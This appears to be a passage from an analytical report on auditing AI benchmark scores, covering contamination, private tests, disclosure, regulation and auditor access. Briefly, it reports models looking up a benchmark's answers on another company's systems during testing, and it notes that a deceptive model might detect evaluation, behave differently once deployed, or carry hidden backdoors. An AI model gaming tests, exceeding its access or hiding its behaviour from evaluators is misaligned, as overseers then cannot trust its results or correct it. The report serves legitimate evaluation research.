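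An agent can get help from a web search without finding the answer key. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit answers from pages that reveal a question's context and from search results that show only the benchmark's name or a question's ID. Blocking one website leaves many of these available. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models, while being tested, looked for a benchmark's answers on another company's systems.

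A tester can switch off web access, but the score then no longer reflects the product people use. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on tasks designed for searching and ask developers to report which sources they blocked.

### How much does secrecy prevent?

Keeping a test private prevents less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the safeguard that fails to stop it, and find five routes:

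| What helps the model | Example | Stopped by keeping the test private? |
|---|---|---|
| The items, in any wording | A copy of the test in the training data | Yes |
| The sources behind the items | Published case reports behind a medical test | No |
| Knowledge of the outcome | A forecasting question about an event before the training cutoff | No |
| Many similar items | New word problems that follow a familiar template | No |
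| Answers found during the test | A bug fix left in a software project's history | No |

The last row slightly understates the benefit of secrecy. If a test never goes online, an agent can't find a copy by searching, although it may still find an answer in the files it is given. The second row depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that has read the case reports may have useful medical knowledge, but its score is weak evidence that it could diagnose an unfamiliar patient.

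An agent may find different things from one run to the next, so a test's owner can't certify in advance that no agent will look up the answers. The tester has to record, with each score, what the agent could reach and whether anyone checked the logs. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents from developers and evaluators and found none that addressed all five routes. Their two outside coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, with a median agreement of 0.21 out of 1, so the audit's more detailed figures are shaky.

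### FrontierMath and its sponsor

If a test is private, outsiders can't check it for errors like those in FrontierMath. They also can't tell who else has seen the items, which was the subject of an earlier dispute about FrontierMath.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The sponsorship became public around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

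Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. It said that its contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement without permission, but allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. He added that OpenAI employees had publicly described the test as "strongly held out", and that OpenAI fully supported having a separate set it had not seen.

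In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still get the text of the 50 withheld problems. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection is reasonable, because a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or collect training material on the same topics. But his criticism is about what OpenAI could have done, and it doesn't show that the company trained on the problems.

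Later scores give a little evidence on this. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest tier it could see 28 of 48 problems, with solutions, and had neither the problems nor the solutions for the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro scored as follows:

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
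|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the left-hand scores should be higher. They are higher in the easier tiers and lower in the hardest one, but Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. The 10-point gap in the easier tiers has a standard error of about 7.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. A set of 53 problems is too small to rule out a substantial benefit from access. These scores also predate the test's correction in June 2026, and the faulty problems may have been spread unevenly between the two groups.

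The hardest tier comes closer to what Romer asked for, since OpenAI had not seen 20 of its problems. The model did better on those than on the ones OpenAI had seen, which is mildly reassuring.

### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began as an academic project, has no fixed set of questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The prompts keep changing, so memorising old ones should help less. But each prompt goes to the companies whose models answer it, and some companies' models appear far more often than others.

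*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also found that some companies could test several versions of a model in private and withdraw any score they didn't like. Meta had 27 versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

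Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose each version has the same true rating μ, and voting measures it with a standard error of σ. The expected value of the highest of N measured ratings is

μ + σ × E(N)

where E(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions E(N) is about 2, so with a standard error of 10 rating points the best version would appear 20 points better than it is. If the versions really differ, some of the winner's lead is genuine, and picking it is ordinary product development. New votes on the chosen version alone would show how much of the lead was luck.

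Arena data are also valuable for training. When the researchers raised their share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as overfitting to the leaderboard. But training on real users' requests may also make a model more useful to real users, and a test built from the same kind of request can't distinguish that improvement from overfitting.

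Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models rarely appeared. They disclose this, and they also submitted private versions to measure the effect. In a December 2024 policy post, the organisers had committed to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues believe their complaints partly prompted that post, and say they continued to see unequal rates afterwards. They accept that private testing can be useful, because it lets the public try models still in development without knowing whose they are. Their main demands are that every score be made public and that each company have a published limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

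### Public design, private content

Trust in a private test may depend less on how many items the owner publishes than on what else the owner explains. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a test's content from its design. The content is the items, the answer key and the rules that turn answers into a final score. The design is an account of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does so.

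| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Public, apart from some medical items | Public, with documented scenarios and metrics |
| SAT, the American college entrance exam | Private | Public specifications and studies of validity |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute | Private, often even after the test | Published protocols, with less detail on the tasks |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users, with a public scoring formula | Public rules and ranking method |
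| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Private | Broad categories public, with few specifics |

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public, and the SAT is their closest example. Its owner keeps the questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades. The comparison is imperfect because a company that runs its own model receives every question in full, while a student can't memorise the whole paper and pass it on. NIST avoids this problem by having companies submit their software, which it runs on data the companies never see.

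Part of the case for secrecy comes from economic theory. If a test-maker announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting its metrics, a developer can't know which will count, so it has to improve on all of the metrics instead of concentrating on the easiest. In one economic model, this works better than any transparent scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the test-maker about which metrics it finds easy. AI companies may not behave like the firms in that model.

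The proposal to keep both test items and scoring rules private seems right about the items but doubtful about the scoring rules. Outsiders could examine the grading for the Open LLM Leaderboard and TAU-bench, which is how they discovered that the first was rejecting correct answers and that an agent could pass tasks in the second by doing nothing. Scoring rules can be public while the items stay secret. Publishing FrontierMath's design wouldn't have revealed its faulty problems, so a private test also needs someone to inspect the items.

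### Splits, fresh items and delayed release

The simplest compromise is to publish a random part of the test set, keep the rest private, and test models on both parts. Outsiders can inspect the public part for errors, and a model that does much better on it than on the private part has probably trained on it. The public part reliably represents the private one only if the owner chose it at random, because hand-picked examples may be cleaner or easier than the rest.

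The private part still leaks if the tester has to send it to a developer's servers. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, therefore has a "semi-private" set for models that companies offer only online, and a separate set that is never sent out. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set for this reason.

Another option is to keep writing new items. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automates this for factual questions. The software looks up when a model's training data end, finds facts that changed after that date, and builds questions about them. It also builds questions about facts from before the date, so testers can compare the two. The test's owner has to replace the questions regularly, and each edition may differ in difficulty. The owner can estimate that difference by repeating some old items in the new edition, but has to keep those items secret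 in the meantime.

With delayed release, the owner publishes the test items when it retires them. Outsiders can then look for mistakes and rescore the saved answers, though this comes too late for a buyer who has already chosen a model. The owner should announce the release date in advance, because it could otherwise keep an embarrassing test private indefinitely. Delayed release suits ordinary exam questions much better than hazardous or personal material.

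In a few fields, a test can be completely public because it has no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other systems solved none. There was no solution to leak when the test began, but the literature may contain most of one, and a problem is of little use as a test once someone publishes a proof. The approach depends on automatic checking, so it can't be used to test medical advice or translation into Tamil.

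### Who can run a hidden test?

Someone has to bring the hidden items and the model together, and a developer may be as protective of its weights as the test-maker is of its questions. Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports five ways of doing this:

| Arrangement | Who can see the items? | Who can see the weights? | Whom or what must the parties trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model online | Test owner and developer | Developer | The developer not to train on the items |
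| The test owner runs an open-weight model | Test owner | Everyone | The test owner to run the test correctly |
| A custodian runs both | Test owner and custodian | Developer and custodian | The custodian |
| Confidential hardware | Test owner | Developer | The hardware |
| Cryptographic computation | Test owner | Developer | The cryptography, and both sides to follow the protocol |

A custodian is the easiest arrangement to understand. The developer sends the model, the test owner sends the test items, and the custodian runs the test and returns the score. The custodian must be an organisation that both sides trust, and a break-in there could expose both the model and the items.

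Confidential hardware is a processor that keeps data hidden even from the company operating the machine. The model's owner and the test's owner both send encrypted files, and the processor decrypts them internally and releases only the results. With cryptographic computation, the two sides exchange scrambled messages to calculate the result jointly, without either learning the other's data. The efficient version requires the model's structure to be public, although its weights can stay secret.

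For Llama 2 7B and a test of 5,153 items, confidential hardware took about 1% longer per item than an ordinary machine, while cryptographic computation took about 12.3 seconds per item instead of 0.05. At those rates, the full test using cryptographic computation would take around 18 hours instead of five minutes, and the two machines would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which may be fair for a small model and short inputs, but it looks impractical for a current model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before each answer.

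None of the five arrangements guarantees that the model tested is the one customers get. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could swap versions between testing and launch. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would identify it without revealing how it works. Someone would still have to confirm that the ID belongs to the model in use.

### Checking a hidden test by opening items at random

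An auditor can estimate the quality of a private test from a small random sample. But a dishonest owner could learn which items the auditor wants to see and then prepare good ones. Rajore and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the items and stops the owner from changing them after handing over the commitment.

1. The owner makes a commitment for every item and its answer. One common method is to add a secret random number to the text and compute a short fingerprint of the result.
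2. The owner gives all the fingerprints to the auditor, which reveals nothing about the items.
3. The auditor picks some item numbers at random.
4. The owner hands over those items, their answers and the secret random numbers.
5. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints. If they match, these are the items that the owner committed to.
6. The auditor checks the questions and answers for mistakes.

If a share ε of the items is bad and the auditor opens k of them, the probability of missing every bad item is about

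(1 − ε)ᵏ

With 5% bad items and 60 openings, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The auditor would therefore find at least one bad item about 95% of the time. Opening 100 items reduces the chance of missing them all to 0.6%. (The formula treats the draws as independent. If the test has only 1,000 items, the figure for 60 openings is slightly lower, at 4.2%.)

| Share of bad items | Chance that 60 openings miss them all | Openings needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
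|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 42% | practically zero | 6 |

The last row is FrontierMath's error rate before its correction. An auditor who opened six questions at random would probably have found an error, if they could recognise it.

If all 60 sampled items are good, the auditor can say that a test with 5% or more bad items would rarely have passed. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the test is good, and it may well contain a few errors. If six of the 60 are bad, the best estimate is that 10% of the test is bad, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

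The owner could still show the auditor a good test and use a different one on the models. Rajore and colleagues therefore want developers to receive the same fingerprints as the auditor. The owner must then prove that the items used on the models match those fingerprints. Confidential hardware can check this directly, while the cryptographic method requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

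Opening items at random also makes the test less secret. Opening sixty would show the auditor almost 18% of FrontierMath's 338 problems. An auditor who checks items one at a time can't easily tell that a whole topic is missing. A commitment shows only that the items haven't changed, so it would not have revealed that OpenAI already had most of the FrontierMath solutions.

### When both sides have secrets

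Bucknall and colleagues give a general description of the conflict. Let P_D be the information that a developer wants to keep private and R_E the information that an evaluator needs from the developer. Let P_E and R_D be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the developer's needs. There is a mutual privacy problem if

P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need the training data to judge whether a good answer came from memory, and the developer may refuse because the data are valuable, personal or legally risky. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer needs to receive the test items.

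The paper argues that most existing proposals for external evaluation protect only the developer's secrets, which fits the evidence on leaks through online testing. It also argues that external evaluation can't be effective unless the developer's and the evaluator's secrets are both safe. This is too strong as a general rule, because an evaluator can learn a lot from public test items or from a model with open weights. It is more convincing for private tests of closed models, where the alternative is a promise such as the verbal agreement over FrontierMath.

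A trial by EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, addressed the developer's half of the problem by having an evaluator search a private training set without being able to read it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the trial, in which EleutherAI played the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure but invented contents, then wrote a search program and tested it on that data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and returned only a summary.

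The keyword search was meant to find documents about three biological agents, which the organisers chose as relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis", a soil bacterium | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV", a respiratory virus | 0.11 | 0.60 |
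| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

For RSV, about nine out of ten returned documents were false alarms, and the search still missed 40% of the relevant ones. The organisers respond that they were testing the procedure rather than the search method, and needed only a yes or no answer about whether the material was present. That is fair for this trial, but they could measure how much the search missed only because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching a real company's data wouldn't know how much had been missed, so a "no" would be hard to interpret.

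The same procedure could measure the overlap between a private test and private training data. But the developer reviews the program before running it, so test items in the program would no longer be secret. The evaluator could instead send fingerprints of long word sequences from the test. The developer could then identify only the sequences that its data already contained, though the search would miss reworded copies.

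The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised documents. A developer with something to hide could leave out the worst files or alter the summary. EleutherAI and OpenMined list verifying the data and the results as future work.

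## What do developers disclose, and what must they disclose?

Checking a private test always requires the developer's cooperation, and most checks on public tests require records that only the developer has. An audit therefore depends on what developers disclose. Developers announce most results in press releases and blog posts, and Baack and colleagues point out that they choose which benchmarks to highlight there. The scores are easy to find, but the information needed to check them is usually hard to find. European law requires developers to document much more, but mostly for regulators.

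### Thirteen companies and four indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey led from Stanford University, gives a company one point for each of 100 disclosures about its flagship model. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 points. The average in 2024 was 58. Four of the indicators matter most to someone checking a test result:

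- Capabilities evaluation: the company tests the model's abilities before release and publishes the results when it releases the model.
- External reproducibility: the company publishes the code and prompts for those tests.
- Train-test overlap: the company measures how far its training data overlap with the test data, and publishes the answer.
- External risk evaluation: the company names the outside parties it has contracted to test the model for risks.

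| Company | Total out of 100 | Capabilities evaluation | Reproducibility | Overlap | External risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | 41 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
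| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 18 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | 14 | Yes | No | No | No |

Good scores help sell a model, and every company except Midjourney, which makes an image generator, published some scores. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run their models, but testers still have to guess parts of the set-up behind the published scores.

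No company earned the index's point for reporting overlap between its training data and test data. Zhang and colleagues earlier credited OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer with adequate figures for older models, so companies can evidently produce these figures when they choose to. The index leaves out non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI, whose open training data let anyone measure the overlap.

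A company earns the point for external risk evaluation by naming its contractors, whose work is a second-party audit by the definitions in the first section. The point doesn't show who set the scope of the work or whether the contractor could publish it. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM made its tests reproducible.

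Google explained some of its refusals to disclose, citing the risk of data poisoning for training data, and trade secrets for computing power and model architecture. Wan and colleagues list no reason for withholding an evaluation's code and prompts, and it is hard to think of a good one when the benchmark is already public. A developer has a better case for withholding the prompts of a private or hazardous test.

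### How much of the fall is a change of yardstick?

Changes to the indicators probably explain most of the difference in scores from the previous edition. The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators and 36 altered ones, and only nine are unchanged. Many are stricter. For example, Wan and colleagues no longer give a point for a description as vague as "text generation" and now require a list of the abilities that the developer specifically trained for.

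The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index with an average of 21.5 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Amazon 2 and AI21 Labs fewer than 10. These nine lost 5 or 6 points on average, so about two thirds of the headline fall of 17 points comes from scoring a different set of companies.

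Less cooperation from companies may explain part of the remaining loss. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a transparency report for the index, but only 30% did in 2025. When a company didn't, the researchers searched for the information themselves, and the resulting reports scored about half as much on average. On six indicators based on information anyone can find, such as open weights or published terms of use, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports therefore seem less open in general, but the gap is smaller than the total scores suggest.

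Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its compute provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These examples don't concern evaluations. The index can't show a trend in the overlap or reproducibility of tests, because the overlap indicator is new and the researchers hadn't previously set a clear standard for reproducibility.

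The index has other weaknesses. Its host centre at Stanford has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, although the researchers state that these did not affect the scores. Companies could also dispute their initial scores, and these disputes raised scores by 9.71 points on average. The models are now old, since the companies and researchers chose them in May 2025, when OpenAI's flagship was o3. Wan and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2026, but the index's website still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest.

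### What 102,000 published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual results instead of companies. Its platform of the same name combines the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of models and benchmarks. The platform covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

The platform flags a result if the record lacks the temperature or maximum answer length. For agent tests, it also requires the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

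The 96.5% figure is a rough guide to how many results outsiders could rerun. The flag can be too strict, because temperature is irrelevant when the harness compares the probabilities of the answer options, as it often does for base models. It can also be too lenient, because it doesn't require the random seed or the type of hardware. The platform collects many results by converting files and copying leaderboards, so a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix may count as missing.

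A similar problem affects the finding on documentation. The median benchmark had information for three of the 28 fields in a form (10.7%). Most of the descriptive fields come from cards that another system generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, though its makers may have documented it well in a paper that the system hadn't processed.

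The finding about independent confirmation is less sensitive to such gaps. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for just 15.1% of pairs in agent tests, their highest share in any category, and for 0.8% in safety tests.

When several organisations did report the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 groups where scores could be compared. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Others may come from set-ups that nobody recorded.

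### How well do agent benchmarks document their tests?

Two researchers spent an afternoon trying to find out why two reports gave scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified for what was nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and determines when it must stop. One had used the official scaffold, which had since changed, and the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

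In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored how fully twelve benchmark papers and their public code disclose five items: the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures by type. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, averaged 0.66.

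The harness category raises the agent average in the researchers' own scores. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness, and their overall average would be 0.36 without that category. The researchers suggest instead that the category lowers the average, since it doesn't apply to the older tests.

The marks for cost are less convincing. The MBPP paper got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training time but got zero because it leaves out the cost of running the test. If MBPP had also scored zero, the average for the older tests would be 0.59, so the gap would shrink but not disappear.

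Two results depend less on the scorer's judgement. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so a reader can't tell whether a score took one attempt or a thousand. None identified the software environment by a fingerprint of its contents, either. Several gave a name and version label, but the owner can later move that label to different software.

In this pilot study, one person scored each paper once, and for two papers had only the abstract and the public code. The papers introduce benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how developers later report results on those benchmarks. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they recommend changing the harness to save the missing details automatically.

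### What do the proposed reporting formats ask for?

Researchers have proposed several standard formats to fill these gaps. *EvalCards* (not the Evaluation Cards platform) describes a format for summarizing one model's results. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a questionnaire about one evaluation. The agent study includes a file format for a single run.

| Format | What a record describes | Main contents | Test items or item-level data |
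|---|---|---|---|
| *EvalCards* | One model | Languages tested; benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability; safety tests; outside risk assessments | Prompts available, but no item-level data |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation | 27 questions on its makers, purpose, data, grading and reliability | A description of the data, which can stay private |
| Evaluation Cards | Results joined to facts about the model and benchmark | 28 fields, plus who reported each result and whether reports agree | The underlying database can hold item-level data |
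| Agent-run file | One run of a test | Benchmark version, harness, settings, cost and failures | Numbers of failures by type |

None of the formats requires anyone to release the test items. The formats mainly help readers work out what a score refers to. For example, Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. Their platform traces the score to a particular test called MATH-500, one part of that test, and the leaderboard that reported the score, none of which the claim mentions.

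A completed form can still be wrong. *EvalCards* includes a sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, that lists a score of 81.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and another score for using tools. Those results are surprising for a model that only continues text, and the card probably contains the post-trained model's scores. A reader could miss such an error because every score is in the correct field. The card also gives no metric for six of its eleven results and reports no safety tests.

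The bigger obstacle is getting people to use the forms. Reuel and colleagues designed their platform to extract most fields from existing sources because, they observe, few evaluators have adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. This saves work but can't recover settings that nobody wrote down. *EvalCards* also recommends that developers publish a way to challenge a result, with deadlines for their reply. No automatic tool can supply that process, which may be more useful to an auditor than another field about the model.

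### What does the law require?

No law covered here requires developers to publish their test items.

| Rule | Results | Methods | Test items | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | A description of the test data | EU and national authorities, on request |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, in detail | A few sample inputs and outputs | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public |
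| California's SB 53 | A summary, for catastrophic risks | The general approach | No | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No | The public and a new state office |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, roughly its term for foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluation. The developer must provide this on request to the AI Office, part of the Commission, or to national authorities.

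Companies that build products on the model get a shorter document, and the Act doesn't list evaluation results among its required contents. The public gets only a summary of the training data, and the summary is too general to search for test questions. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A hospital that adapts a small open model therefore has no right under these provisions to see how the developer tested it.

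The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and document the criteria, metrics and results. The AI Office can also demand further information and run its own tests on the model.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Its safety chapter requires developers to report to the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

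This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring item-level data, but five samples are too few to estimate a test's error rate well. If 5% of the items were faulty, five random samples would include no faulty ones about 77% of the time. The samples are more useful for showing a regulator what the test looks like.

The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare under its transparency chapter, but doesn't require it. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies they scored had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other five, with most of the gap in subjects such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code had affected overall transparency, because it came out halfway through their work. They expect the required summaries of training data to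 raise scores in the next edition. One leader of the index also helped write the Code.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish basic facts about each new model they release, such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a general safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

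The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. So a company can comply without explaining how it obtained its model's score on a mathematics test. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but must justify doing so and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

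New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to what an auditor needs. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests, though this duty would not have given outsiders the records automatically. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

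### A federal bill and Canadian guidance

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI systems to take part before deployment. Developers would also have to give the department material such as code, training data and model weights on request.

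The Canadian guidance for evaluators, introduced in the first section, is only advice, and its exceptions are sensible. But almost any unpublished test is at risk of contamination, so without a time limit, an evaluator could use the contamination exception to withhold nearly everything.

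## Are released test data enough for an audit?

Suppose a developer did much more than the law requires and published the items, prompts, harness and item-level data for every test it reported. Outsiders could recalculate the scores, regrade the answers and look for faulty questions. They would still know little about how the model behaves on tasks that nobody tested, or how the developer uses it internally.

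Released test data can be enough to check a reported result, although saved answers don't prove that the named model produced them, so a sceptical auditor will want to rerun at least a sample. Finding out how a model behaves is a much larger job that also requires access to the model, new questions, computing power, and enough independence to publish unwelcome findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors a mostly confirmatory role in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). They may confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise.

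A model may also recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during evaluation and behave differently once deployed, and concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that these evaluators currently lack the access and time for rigorous tests.

### Levels of access

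The standard case for deeper access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish four main levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Run test sets and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Use those probabilities to search for failures |
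| White-box | The weights, the internal calculations and the ability to retrain the model | Search more efficiently, study the mechanism behind a failure, and look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Trace a problem to its source and design better tests |

The main argument against audits that rely only on queries is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. They also can't tell whether a response reflects the model itself or the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

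Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

Companies worry that white-box access would let someone copy the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but can't take the weights away. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim was about source code, so it doesn't directly answer the case for access to weights or training data.

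The paper argues convincingly that deeper access allows more kinds of test. It doesn't measure how much each extra level of access improves an audit, or test whether more queries could achieve the same improvement.

### How much does extra access help?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this on three tasks. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever information the auditor can see and returns a verdict. They varied three resources:

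- Access started with the model's final answer, then added its raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation.
- Data meant the number of queries to the model.
- Compute meant the number of parameters in the probe.

The researchers trained a probe for every combination of access level and number of queries, with 64 runs of each, and compared the results. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

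| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
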